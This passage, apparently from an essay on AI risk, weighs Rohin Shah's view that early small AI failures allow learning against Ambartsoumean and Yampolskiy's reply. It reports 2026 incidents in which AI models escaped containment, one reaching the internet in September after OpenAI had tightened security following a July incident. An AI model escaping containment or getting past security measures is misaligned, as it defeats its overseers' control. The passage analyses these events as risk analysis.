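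In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI development would go well by default, partly because AI systems would probably fail in small ways before they failed catastrophically, and people would learn from the small failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it will fail, so people may not get to learn from small failures first.

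The events of 2026 fit the first half of Shah's argument well. The failures came early, did limited damage and led companies to pause and rebuild their safeguards. The second half is less certain, because another model reached the internet in September even though OpenAI had tightened security after the July incident. After the orangutan Ken Allen's escapes in the summer of 1985, his keepers had about 20 months before the next one, and they were still containing the same animal. OpenAI had about two months between incidents, and it was training more capable models during that time.
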